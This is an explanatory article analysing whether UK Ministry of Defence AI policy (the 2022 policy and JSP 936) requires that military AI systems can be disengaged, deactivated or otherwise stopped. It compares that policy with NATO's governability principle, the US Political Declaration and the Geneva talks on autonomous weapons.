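# Deactivation and human control in UK Ministry of Defence AI policy

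## The Ministry's AI rules and what it means to stop a system

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) is the British government department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. Its rules on artificial intelligence (AI) cover everything from personnel software to weapons and are based on two documents it wrote itself. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (June 2022) is a policy statement that contains five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (November 2024), published as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), turns these principles into instructions for the people who design, buy, test and operate systems that contain AI.

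It is hard to tell from the two documents whether those people must also be able to stop such a system. The documents differ in legal force, as do individual sentences within them, and "stopping" a machine can mean at least four things.

### Whom the documents bind

The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy is a public statement of what the department intends to do and on what terms, and much of it is in the future tense ("we will"). Its intended readers include companies, allies, officers and officials. The Ministry wanted the policy to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI by giving teams a clear framework for resolving safety, legal and ethical problems early.

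A Joint Service Publication is closer to a rulebook. The Ministry has many of them, on subjects from statistics to health and safety, and they apply across the department rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force alone. *MOD policy for quality (JSP 940)*, for instance, contains "direction and authoritative guidance" on quality in buying and supporting equipment.

JSP 936 binds all MOD staff at every phase of a system's life, from the first idea to disposal. They include researchers, requirements managers, delivery teams, trials units, policy makers and end users. End users include anyone who operates or maintains a system, whatever their rank. The directive does not cover public search engines, predictive text on phones or low-risk office software.

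AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI rules, classes the directive as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. The directive still affects suppliers indirectly, because MOD teams must require them to show that they are competent to deliver the product. The Ministry must also have the same level of confidence in AI from outside as in AI it builds itself. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, made the same point to Parliament in October 2025, in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) reproduces.

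Neither document is an Act of Parliament, so the Ministry can rewrite or withdraw either one without a vote. The law of armed conflict, data protection law and other laws that apply to defence bind the Ministry whatever its policies contain, which is why JSP 936 instructs teams to take legal advice at the start of a project. A team that ignores a compulsory requirement of JSP 936 has disobeyed the Ministry, and its superiors can hold it to account, but it has broken the law only if a statute or treaty independently requires the same thing.

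### From the 2022 policy to the current text

The Ministry of Defence published the 2022 policy alongside its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and intended them to be read together. The Strategy covers ambition and organisation. It gives AI no single owner within defence, but makes two small bodies responsible for keeping the work coherent: the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets policy, and the Defence AI Centre, which offers technical direction.

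The policy left open how it would apply to particular weapons. One of its firmest statements is that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Within months, the government faced a parliamentary question about how officers would know which weapons and practices this allowed. Baroness Goldie replied for the government on 20 September 2022 that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to deliver the policy (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

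The Ministry did not issue the more detailed instructions until 2024. In May of that year, officials told its panel of outside ethics advisers that they had recently issued the new JSP internally and hoped to publish its first part, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The public edition, version 1.1 of Part 1, followed in November. A year later, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the same sequence, with principles first and "more detailed policy directives" after. By then the Ministry was calling Part 1 its "principal policy framework" for the safe and responsible adoption of AI.

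The Ministry undertook to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, counting from the public edition. No later edition of Part 1 appears to have come out by early December 2026, so version 1.1 is still the text to work from. The Ministry may have met its deadline, since a review can leave the wording unchanged. It may also have revised the directive without publishing the new version, as the directive circulated internally for about half a year before publication. Anyone judging a current project would do well to ask which edition the team is using.

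The 2022 policy also seems unchanged. In March 2026 the web page for the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022) showed only its original date, 15 June 2022, and no updates. Pollard still relied on the published principles that April when asked whether the armed services' AI contractors could be legally required to run fully autonomous lethal operations (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026).

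These rules may change, but it is unclear how. On 10 June 2026 the department's leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), an open letter to staff. The letter is mostly about adopting AI faster than adversaries do, but one line in its long list of actions commits the leaders to developing the Ministry's "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI". John Healey, who signed the letter as Defence Secretary, then resigned. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and by September Wes Streeting held the post and Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). The Ministry does not appear to have published the new approach by early December.

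Part 2 of JSP 936 is the guidance on how to comply with Part 1. The Ministry of Defence planned to develop it during 2024 and to include a framework for assessing ethical risk and the detailed duties of the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), the official in each major MOD organisation who answers for responsible AI there. Some form of Part 2 exists, since *The UK's AI Principles*, a web page for teams that build AI for the Ministry, directs them to a "Five Question Primer" in Part 2's first appendix. As of July 2025, another page on the same website, *Supporting Resources*, listed Part 2 as unavailable to the general public, with a note that this might change.

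The Defence AI Centre published a partial substitute, the AI Practitioner's Handbook, in early 2026. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes its templates, checklists and step-by-step map for assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's behaviour. The handbook's content on law, ethics and governance was still in development when the article appeared. Outsiders can therefore read nearly all of JSP 936's compulsory requirements, but much less of the advice on how to meet them.

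### "Must" and "should"

In Part 1, the Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which teams are to consider and apply as far as their circumstances allow.

A single sentence can contain both a requirement and a recommendation. Teams must carry out a hazard analysis to find the dangers that the use of AI introduces, and that analysis should include data failures where the system relies on machine learning. Skipping the analysis breaks the directive, while leaving out data failures departs from recommended practice, and the team should be ready to explain why it did so.

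Even the requirements marked "must" allow some flexibility. Many use words such as "appropriate" or "sufficient", which leave the team to decide, and defend, how much is enough. The Ministry also accepts that some AI cannot meet every requirement. In that case, the team may tailor the directive, meaning depart from a requirement, but must then assess and manage the risk of doing so. AI that was already running when the rules were introduced should align with them as far as possible, and goes through the same tailoring where it cannot.

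The cover note relaxes the requirements further. In it, the Ministry called the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development, and told organisations that fell short to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. That admission was reasonable in 2024, but it means a missed requirement alone is weak evidence of misconduct. The evidence is much stronger if the organisation also has no risk assessment and no plan to comply.

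### Autonomous and automated systems

JSP 936 applies to AI at every level of autonomy, but stopping a system is most problematic when it chooses its own actions. The Ministry of Defence describes an autonomous system as one that works from high-level goals set by human operators. It perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action to bring about the desired state. It can do this "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may still be present". Its overall activity may be predictable even when its individual actions are not. If it contains machine learning, it may change some of its behaviour without human intervention. An automated system can also run with little human involvement, but it performs only pre-programmed actions.

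A drone that patrols the sea around a naval base could be automated or autonomous. An automated drone flies the same circuit of map points every hour. An autonomous one has the goal of watching for boats that approach the base, and it works out where to fly, which boat to follow and for how long. Its operators can predict that it will spend the night following boats, but they may not be able to predict that it will follow a fishing boat out to sea at ten past three.

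The words about human oversight describe what such a machine can do, but do not permit anyone to use it without human involvement. A footnote to the same part of JSP 936 always requires "context-appropriate human involvement", the Ministry's term for human control whose form varies with the system and its use. This involvement must achieve "meaningful human control" over the system's operation and effects. Under the 2022 policy, as the Ministry of Defence explains it, human control of a weapon could mean supervising it in real time or setting its operational parameters. In principle, then, a system can comply while nobody is watching it or standing by to intervene.

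### Four ways to stop a drone

JSP 936 does not define the different ways to stop a system, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose an autonomous drone has mistaken a fishing boat for an intruder and is following it out to sea.

The operator's mildest remedy is disengagement, which means breaking off one action while the system stays on. She orders the drone to leave the boat, and it returns to its patrol. If the drone were armed, the action might be an attack, and the order would have to arrive before the weapon hit its target. Disengagement depends on a working radio link, an operator who has noticed the mistake, and a machine designed to accept a new order partway through a task.

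Deactivation goes further than disengagement and means switching off the system, or one of its functions, while it is operating. For an aircraft, it matters which is switched off. Cutting all power would drop the drone into the water or onto the boat, but shutting down only the software that selects boats to follow would leave it able to fly home. Either way, the drone stops selecting boats to follow, whereas one that has only disengaged could make the same mistake with the next boat.

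Taking the drone out of use is an administrative act in which someone with the authority to do so withdraws it from service until a review has taken place. This needs no special control on the machine, and locking it in a hangar would be enough. The Ministry uses the phrase "taking out of use" in JSP 936, as part of the duty to halt systems that behave outside acceptable bounds. Grounding the drone protects the crews of other boats in the following weeks, but it does not help the crew at sea that night.

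Preset limits can end an action with no human present. For example, before take-off the team might set a drone to turn back when it is five miles from the base or has flown for two hours. The Ministry of Defence describes constraints of this general kind as geospatial, temporal or functional. Limits stored on board can still work when the radio has failed and an operator's orders can't reach the drone. But they only guard against problems that somebody foresaw. If the drone is harassing the wrong boat three miles from the base, an hour into its flight, it will carry on because it is within both limits.

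A fifth expression, "kill switch", may be familiar from newspapers, but it has lately had another meaning in British defence politics. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster connected with Britain's reliance on American technology. The fear is apparently that someone abroad could turn off a British system, rather than that an operator would be unable to turn off a misbehaving drone.

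A military unit can have one of the four ways of stopping a system without having the others. A squadron could have full authority to ground a drone but no means of recalling it in flight, or it could have an excellent recall button but nobody with a duty to ground the drone afterwards. A rule that requires one of the four does not require the rest, so we need to check which of them the Ministry's rules require.

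## What the 2022 policy and its five principles require

The 2022 policy clearly mentions just one of the four ways to stop the patrol drone, preset limits, and only as an option for controlling weapons. The text does not contain "disengage", "deactivate" or any word formed from them, nor does it contain "override", "halt" or "switch off". The nearest terms are "decommissioning" and "disposal", which both refer to the end of a system's service life.

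The policy could require that people be able to stop a system even if it does not name a device for doing so. Any such general duty would most likely come from the five ethical principles in Annex A. Each principle has one main sentence containing "must", followed by a few paragraphs of explanation. In its directive JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence reprinted the five main sentences word for word and told teams to apply the principles however immature the technology is. But it replaced the explanations, so someone who reads only JSP 936 could easily miss some of the policy's most demanding statements about control.

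### The five principles

**Human-centricity** requires teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. These people include MOD staff, civilians and the targets of an attack. Teams should prioritise human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity", and JSP 936 requires them to repeat the analysis for every mode and level of autonomy. The drone's team would therefore have to consider the crew of a fishing boat, and might conclude that a recall button would spare them distress. But the principle requires the team to assess the effects and make them as positive as possible, so a team that weighed the crew's interests properly and still decided against a button could have complied.

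Of the five principles, **Responsibility** comes closest to requiring a way to stop a system. Its main sentence calls for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised" throughout a system's life. A team has to name those means, which might be a radio command, a patrol boundary or an officer who approves each flight.

The explanation in the Ministry of Defence policy adds that teams must spell out "the nature and limitations of that control". For the drone, they would have to state that a recall order fails whenever the radio link does. A team whose drone had no recall order could meet this requirement without adding one, by stating that the operators choose the patrol area and flight time but cannot call the drone back after take-off.

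The Ministry also describes the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes as "essential", even though the level of control will vary. If people must keep that ability while the system is running, they need some power to intervene. But an officer can also influence outcomes before take-off, by keeping the drone away from fishing grounds. The Ministry did not say whether judgement exercised beforehand is enough, though its acceptance of preset parameters for weapons suggests that it is.

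The most forceful provision concerns the duty holder, the named person who is accountable for activities that could endanger life. Nobody may deploy or use a system without clear lines of responsibility and accountability, and the duty holder should not accept that responsibility and accountability without "control commensurate with the various risks", which in effect gives her a reason to refuse. For an unarmed drone that watches boats, a boundary and a two-hour time limit might be enough control. If the drone carried a missile, it could kill a fishing crew inside the boundary, and she could reasonably insist on a way to call off an attack.

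She could also settle for something else, such as a rule that an officer approves every target. She decides what counts as "commensurate", and the provision only works if she is willing to hold up a project that her colleagues want. JSP 936 gives her some help by requiring teams to state where humans are involved in each agreed use of the system. Teams must also re-examine the control when that use changes, so paperwork written for an unarmed drone would not be enough for an armed one.

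A training card, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, gives the principle a much stronger reading. Its list of control measures includes "activation and deactivation protocols", and it calls for designs that let operators intervene or override decisions when necessary. The card comes from a project with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry's research arm, so this reading is not a fringe view. But according to its disclaimer, the card is meant to start discussions and does not replace the processes in JSP 936, so a team that ignored it would break no rule.

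**Understanding** means that people must know enough about a system for their role, and that designers must build systems that make this possible. Operators may need to know when not to use the system and what its "potential fail states" are. A stop control is of little use without this knowledge, because an operator who can't tell that the drone has picked the wrong boat has no reason to recall it. But understanding alone does not give her a way to recall it. The Ministry also accepts in JSP 936 that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. The operator may therefore know how often the drone makes mistakes but not whether it is making one now.

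**Bias and harm mitigation** requires those responsible for a system to "proactively mitigate" unexpected or unintended harms, including those that emerge after the system learns something new or moves to a new setting. The Ministry specifically mentions military harms that result from unpredictable behaviour. Its examples of mitigation include safeguards and performance thresholds throughout a system's life. A recall button is a safeguard, and because the duty is to mitigate harm "wherever possible", a team that could easily have added one would struggle to explain why it did not. Better training data or a ban on flights when the fleet is out might also protect the fishing boat, so the principle supports a stop control where it is a good way to address a particular risk.

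The **reliability** principle requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", to perform within acceptable limits and to undergo regular review. These requirements mostly serve to make emergencies rare, while a stop control is for emergencies that still occur. The Ministry later added resilience, the ability to manage and recover from failure, in JSP 936, which notes that the 2022 policy does not mention it.

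The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that helped the Ministry write the principles, published a summary with a stronger version of this principle on the day the policy came out. In that summary, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), systems must also be demonstrably "safe", with regular monitoring and audits. The summary may preserve wording from a draft, since officials had asked their ethics advisers in March 2021 whether to add the language of safety or trust. The principle that the Ministry adopted does not include "safe". A duty to show that the drone is safe would have helped the case for a stop control, because the team would have had to explain what happens when the drone goes wrong.

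### Weapons that choose their own targets

The policy requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that "identify, select and attack targets", a sequence that runs from noticing a possible target to firing at it. This rule is in the body of the text, outside the five principles. It does not cover software that only points out targets for a person to attack, although the principles still apply to that software.

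The Ministry of Defence accepts preset parameters as an alternative to live supervision, so the rule does not guarantee that anyone can stop an attack. Suppose an armed version of the patrol drone may attack only uncrewed boats, inside a marked zone, for a single night. Under the policy, setting those limits can count as enough human involvement, even if nobody can call off an attack after it has begun. Live supervision does not guarantee a way to stop an attack either, because an officer might watch the drone's video all night with no means of ordering it to stop.

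The Ministry argued openly that people can keep rigorous control of AI without always supervising it live, and that live supervision could be a harmful constraint, for instance when a ship has to shoot down very fast missiles. It also said that more autonomous weapons are not necessarily more capable, and made teams of people and machines its default. Projects may therefore use preset limits but have to justify them case by case, and the policy contains no general preference for weapons that run alone.

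*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), which replies to a Lords committee that investigated AI in weapons, explains what the UK Government counts as human involvement. Involvement happens wherever qualified people "influence, direct or limit" what a system does. Before use, this includes testing and operator training. During use, it includes targeting procedures, setting parameters and monitoring performance. Afterwards, it includes investigations and software updates. The Government did not list a power to call off an attack, though one would fit among the measures during use.

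The Government agreed that operators need training that gives them the "confidence and capacity to override decisions where necessary". Its only reservation was about how much technical knowledge this requires. Such training makes little sense unless operators can override the weapon. But the Government agreed only to train people, and "where necessary" leaves open which weapons need an override function.

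### "Fully autonomous" weapons in Annex C

Annex C is a one-page statement on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the term diplomats use in United Nations talks on the subject. In it, the Ministry of Defence stated that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The annex does not define "fully autonomous", so this may not amount to a promise not to build weapons that nobody can stop. In context, the phrase seems to refer to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. Because preset parameters can count as involvement, a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own within preset limits may not be "fully autonomous" in the Ministry's sense.

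The Lords committee proposed defining a weapon as fully autonomous if, once someone had switched it on, it could find, choose and attack targets with lethal force "without further intervention by an operator". That definition would have included the armed patrol drone, whatever boundary its team had set.

The UK Government rejected the proposal for two main reasons. It feared that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain types of weapon, and that hostile states would ignore the treaty. It also objected that the committee had considered what a weapon could do at one stage of its life but not the controls at other stages. A ban on that basis could cover a weapon even if its operators had disabled its autonomous functions.

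The second objection has some force, but it is an argument for a better definition. Without one, outsiders have no firm way to check whether Britain is keeping the promise in Annex C. Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations, had already told the Lords that Britain appeared to be an "international outlier" on defining autonomous weapons (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

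The annex also says that Britain opposes weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement "throughout their lifecycle". The Government's later explanation makes it hard to read this phrase as requiring a control that lets a person stop an attack, even though an attack is part of a weapon's lifecycle. The explanation counts decisions at "numerous points" in a lifecycle that runs from design to the review of past operations, and it does not require a human decision at every moment in between.

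### How the Ministry drafted the text

By March 2021 officials had spent more than a year consulting over 120 people from more than 80 organisations, according to the first minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021). The panel of academics, company executives, campaigners and officials gave advice but made no decisions. It began with a draft the Ministry had already written.

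In that draft, human control was part of a principle called Accountability. The officials asked whether their wording about "context-specific levels of human control" diluted its message. Richard Moyes, whose organisation Article 36 campaigns on weapons, wanted to separate accountability from control, and the minutes also record a suggestion to make meaningful control a separate principle. Merel Ekelhof, an expert on military AI, agreed with separating them but doubted that control was a relevant concept beyond weapons, because other tools involve so much delegated or automated control. Later that month, according to the second set of minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021), the panel discussed whether the principle should explain the benefits of human control more fully.

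The Ministry renamed the principle but left control inside it, which probably weakened the case for a stop control. In the published text, control is mainly there so that someone can answer for what a system does, and a signed approval or a preset boundary can ensure that about as well as a recall button. If the Ministry had made control a separate principle, it would have had to explain what control is for, and one obvious purpose is to stop a machine's harmful behaviour.

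In October 2021 the Ministry agreed to review what its forthcoming policy would include about autonomous weapons, according to the third set of minutes in the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2021). It hoped to publish within two weeks, but the policy took another eight months. The panel had no part in the department's policies on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety, according to a disclaimer in Annex B of the published text. A discussion of stop controls would have fitted most naturally into one of those two areas. The minutes of the panel's three meetings before publication record no such discussion, although the Ministry blacked out some passages.

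The Ministry can fairly claim that the panel helped with the five principles, but not that it endorsed the weapons rule or Annex C. Even that help was limited. Drone Wars' *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) reports that a panel member told the Lords the panel had so far only received drafts and given feedback. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022) minutes record that when the panel met again, after the final text was published, members discussed the "subtle change of focus" to context-appropriate human involvement and recommended "bounded autonomy" as a way to manage systems that adapt. The Government argued in 2024 that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's terms of reference. If so, the Ministry could have consulted the panel about them.

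### Would a stop requirement be arbitrary?

The policy contains no explanation for the missing stop clause. In it, the Ministry of Defence makes a general argument against restricting AI at the outset, comparing it to electricity. People who plan a large electrical system begin with what they want it to achieve. They do not normally debate whether using electricity makes the project irresponsible, because engineers deal with the dangers through design, manufacture, use and disposal. The Ministry wanted to treat AI similarly, with safety coming from processes across the department rather than from "early self-imposed limitations", which might be arbitrary, constraining and quickly out of date.

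In the cover note to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence returned to the argument that whether a system complies depends on how it does something, not what it does. A team could deliver the same idea well or badly, so the Ministry considers it impossible to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way.

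This is a reasonable case against banning whole categories of system. A drone that follows boats might harass fishermen or rescue them, and an early ban would prevent both. A stop requirement concerns how the drone works, so the project could go ahead as long as someone could call the drone off. Such a requirement is the right sort of rule by the cover note's own test.

A requirement for a stop control would not be arbitrary, because the policy lists unpredictable behaviour among the main challenges of military AI and a stop control directly addresses it. The requirement might become outdated if it specified a device such as a radio-linked red button, but it could instead say that someone must be able to end harmful behaviour in time, which would not depend on any particular technology.

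The Ministry's concern about constraints is harder to answer. An underwater drone may be out of contact for days, and a missile a second from impact cannot be recalled. An enemy might also learn to forge the stop signal and switch off a ship's defences during an attack. Requiring every system to always obey a live stop command would exclude some useful systems and make others more dangerous.

A rule can allow for such cases, however. Britain's Electricity at Work Regulations 1989 require a suitable means of cutting off the supply to equipment "where necessary to prevent danger", so factory planners have to consider how someone will turn the machines off. A military version could require a stop control wherever one was practicable and would reduce the danger, and make teams that left it out explain what protection they had provided instead.

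The Ministry accepts some universal rules. It requires defined means of control for all AI, and human involvement in all weapons that select and attack targets. In Annex C it also called it "key" to identify the characteristics that would make a weapon inherently unable to comply with the law of armed conflict. Identifying them comes close to drawing up a list of unacceptable systems, which the cover note rules out.

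Soon after the policy was published, outside researchers Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues responded in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. They accepted that many decisions must depend on the case but asked the Ministry for some "red lines in advance", for clarity and consistency. The ethics panel's minutes for July 2022 also record a need for guidance on red lines. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher on the panel, warned against being too prescriptive and preferred a method for weighing trade-offs. A qualified stop requirement could meet both concerns, since teams would know what the Ministry expected and could still argue for an exception.

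The electricity argument therefore explains why the Ministry would avoid an absolute rule, but not why it left out a qualified one. The Ministry could have modelled one on the governability principle in NATO's AI strategy, which mentions both disengagement and deactivation. The UK Government says the Ministry played a leading role in developing that strategy.

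## Disengagement and deactivation clauses Britain has endorsed abroad

As a NATO member, Britain had accepted a clause about switching off misbehaving AI before the Ministry published its 2022 policy. The clause is part of the governability principle in NATO's 2021 AI strategy. Britain later endorsed a similar clause in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States developed. Britain has also co-sponsored papers at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that mention weapons able to deactivate themselves.

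### NATO's governability principle

NATO's strategy contains six principles for all types of military AI. Under the governability principle, AI applications will allow for suitable interaction between people and machines, for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour.

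Britain endorsed the principles as a member of NATO, whose revised AI strategy of 2024 records that the allies had endorsed all six. The revised strategy names governability but does not repeat the clause on disengagement. This does not seem to weaken the clause, because the strategy calls for NATO to adopt AI in accordance with the principles. In its plan for autonomous systems, NATO also applies all six principles to those that use AI.

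Most of the NATO principles have a counterpart in the Ministry's 2022 policy:

| NATO principle | Nearest counterpart in the 2022 policy |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Legal compliance, which the policy covers outside its five principles |
| Responsibility and Accountability | Responsibility |
| Explainability and Traceability | Understanding |
| Reliability | Reliability |
| Bias Mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
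| Governability | Responsibility covers means of control, and Bias and harm mitigation covers unexpected harms; neither mentions disengagement or deactivation |
| None | Human-centricity |

The British wording closest to the NATO clause is the Responsibility principle's call for "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". People might exercise all of that control before the system is launched, whereas NATO's clause is about being able to act when a system goes wrong.

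A team whose patrol drone cannot be recalled can therefore satisfy the Responsibility principle by saying so openly, but it would struggle to satisfy governability. If the drone harasses a fishing boat inside its permitted area, nobody can stop it until it lands.

Grounding the drone the next morning probably doesn't satisfy the governability clause, which concerns what the application itself allows for. The team could reply that disengagement and deactivation are only examples, and that grounding the drone is also a step. This reading is possible but weak, because anyone can lock away any machine, so the clause would rule nothing out.

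The NATO clause doesn't specify that a person must disengage or deactivate the system, so onboard software that detects a fault and sends a drone home might be enough. That flexibility helps with difficult cases such as an underwater drone that is out of contact for days. The clause also covers only unintended behaviour. If a drone is correctly following a suspicious boat and the drone's commander learns that the boat is carrying refugees, the clause does not clearly require a way to call the drone off.

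### Does "complementary" bring governability in?

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence describes its principles as "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's. A team might take "complementary" to mean that the two lists form a whole, so that governability applies to British projects too. Each list has a principle that the other lacks, which gives this reading some support.

The rest of the directive makes that reading hard to defend. The sentence contains neither "must" nor "should", and it comes in a passage about building trust with allies. The directive's references include a NATO report on technology trends but not NATO's principles.

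The Ministry also uses its own policy to judge AI that crosses borders. Before Britain uses another country's AI, the RAISO must be satisfied that it meets the 2022 policy. When Britain shares its own AI, the RAISO should check as far as possible that the partner's use would comply with that policy. Neither check includes NATO's principles. "Complementary" therefore describes a similarity and does not oblige the Ministry to apply governability.

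British policy addresses unintended behaviour through JSP 936, which includes a duty to halt systems that behave unacceptably. That duty does not itself give the operator a control for halting them.

Governability could still affect British teams indirectly. JSP 936 requires organisations that develop AI to review the latest government and commercial standards and guidance, and to consider applying even the optional ones. A team could treat NATO's principles as part of that guidance. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is also developing a certification standard for responsible AI, and the Ministry plans to use the results in Part 2 of JSP 936 and in future editions of Part 1. If the standard includes a test of governability, British teams may eventually have to show how they would disengage or deactivate their systems.

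### The Political Declaration

The United States presented the Political Declaration at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The declaration covers all military AI, from weapons to payroll software. That November, the U.S. State Department (2023) named the United Kingdom among the states that had endorsed it.

*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the Declaration with a commentary. Steene and Jenks both work for the US Department of Defense, and Steene helped to develop the Declaration. Under paragraph J, states should adopt "appropriate safeguards" against failures, such as the ability to respond when a system shows unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

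The Declaration's wording is weaker than NATO's. NATO's principle requires the ability to take steps such as deactivation. The Declaration includes the ability to respond only as an example of a safeguard, so a state could argue that it had chosen different safeguards. The Declaration also uses "should" where NATO uses "will".

Steene and Jenks think the choice should depend on what could go wrong, with stricter safeguards for more serious consequences. They do not assume that a person will trigger deactivation, and give the example of a space rocket with an automatic system that monitors the flight and can destroy the rocket faster than a human controller could.

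An American description of the Declaration is firmer than paragraph J of the text Britain endorsed. It includes a standard that "high-consequence applications" be "capable of being deactivated" if they show unintended behaviour. By that standard, an armed patrol drone would need an off switch, while payroll software might not.

### What a political commitment binds Britain to do

The Declaration is expressly not legally binding, and NATO's strategy is a policy document rather than a treaty, so Britain would not break international law merely by failing to follow either clause. Other governments could still complain that Britain had not kept its word, and members of Parliament could demand an explanation.

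Both documents still commit states to act. In NATO's strategy, the allies "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider for deployment follows the principles, which the strategy treats as a baseline. The strategy acknowledges that some allies have their own principles but does not exempt those allies from NATO's. States that endorse the Declaration undertake to implement its measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done.

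These promises apply to the British government, which has to pass them on to project teams through its own rules. If an engineer designs a drone without a recall order and it falls short of a NATO principle, the engineer has disobeyed the Ministry only if the design also breaks a British instruction, such as a requirement in JSP 936 or in the project's contract.

Britain can reasonably argue that it has implemented the Declaration, because JSP 936 requires testing, monitoring and constraints on a system's behaviour, all of which could count as appropriate safeguards. It is harder to show that Britain has implemented the NATO clause, because no sentence in JSP 936 requires a system to allow for disengagement, deactivation or an equivalent step while it is running.

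The government also did not mention the Declaration in October 2026, when an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. According to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that Britain had co-sponsored a UN resolution, supported a series of international meetings on responsible military AI and worked with NATO. The omission is a poor sign for a commitment that Britain promised to publicise, though it does not mean that Britain has withdrawn its endorsement.

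### Self-deactivating weapons in the Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It decides by consensus, so one country can block a text.

Britain has generally argued that states should work out how existing humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed that the experts write a document on this. In a 2023 statement, Britain argued that a ban based on current understanding of the technology would not withstand rapid development.

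In August 2022 Britain joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States in proposing *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies*. The paper lists measures that "can" reduce the risk of attacks on the wrong targets. They include limits on how long, where and on what scale a weapon operates, for instance through "self-destruct, self-deactivation, or self-neutralization mechanisms". It also lists loss of control among the risks that states should consider "as appropriate".

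In *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the six countries this time included the same mechanisms among the features that developers should consider. They stated that the articles create no legal obligation. Britain and ten other states submitted draft articles with the same title in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

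Mechanisms of this kind are usually preset limits. A self-destructing munition blows itself up, while a self-deactivating one stops working, for example when its battery runs out. If the armed patrol drone is set to shut itself down after two hours, it will do so whether it has been following an intruder or a fishing boat. The mechanism limits how long a mistake can last, but it does not let an operator who notices the mistake end it sooner. The draft articles come closer to live control by calling for "readily understandable" controls and listing monitoring as a possible precaution, but neither provision requires a stop command.

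The 2023 draft also describes autonomous weapons as weapons that can find, choose and attack targets on their own after activation. Nine months later, the Lords committee proposed almost identical wording as its definition of "fully" autonomous weapons, and the UK Government rejected it. The two positions are not strictly contradictory, because the sponsors used the description only for the purposes of their draft, but Britain had been able to work with such a definition when it was helping to write the rules.

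The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' own draft, contains a stronger clause than either of these papers. Under this clause, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner" and/or have a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism. The draft would cover the armed patrol drone, because a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of its targets. But the "and/or" would allow the team to fit a two-hour timer instead of a stop command.

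Britain has not endorsed this clause in the way it endorsed NATO's. The experts' consensus was only provisional, since nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. Britain presumably did not block the wording, but it does not appear to have commented on it in public. The clause may have changed since December 2025. By August 2026 the experts had a newer draft, which the International Committee of the Red Cross commented on in a working paper, ICRC (2026).

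### The decision of November 2026

According to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36, Britain did not join a September 2025 statement in which 42 states, including 14 NATO members, declared the draft ready for formal negotiations.

Two months later, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper supporting the draft on behalf of 44 parties to the convention, including 17 NATO members. Britain was again absent from the list and did not join the call for negotiations. In its own paper for the same meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) supported the talks, saying it was ready to work "constructively and proactively" on the experts' existing mandate.

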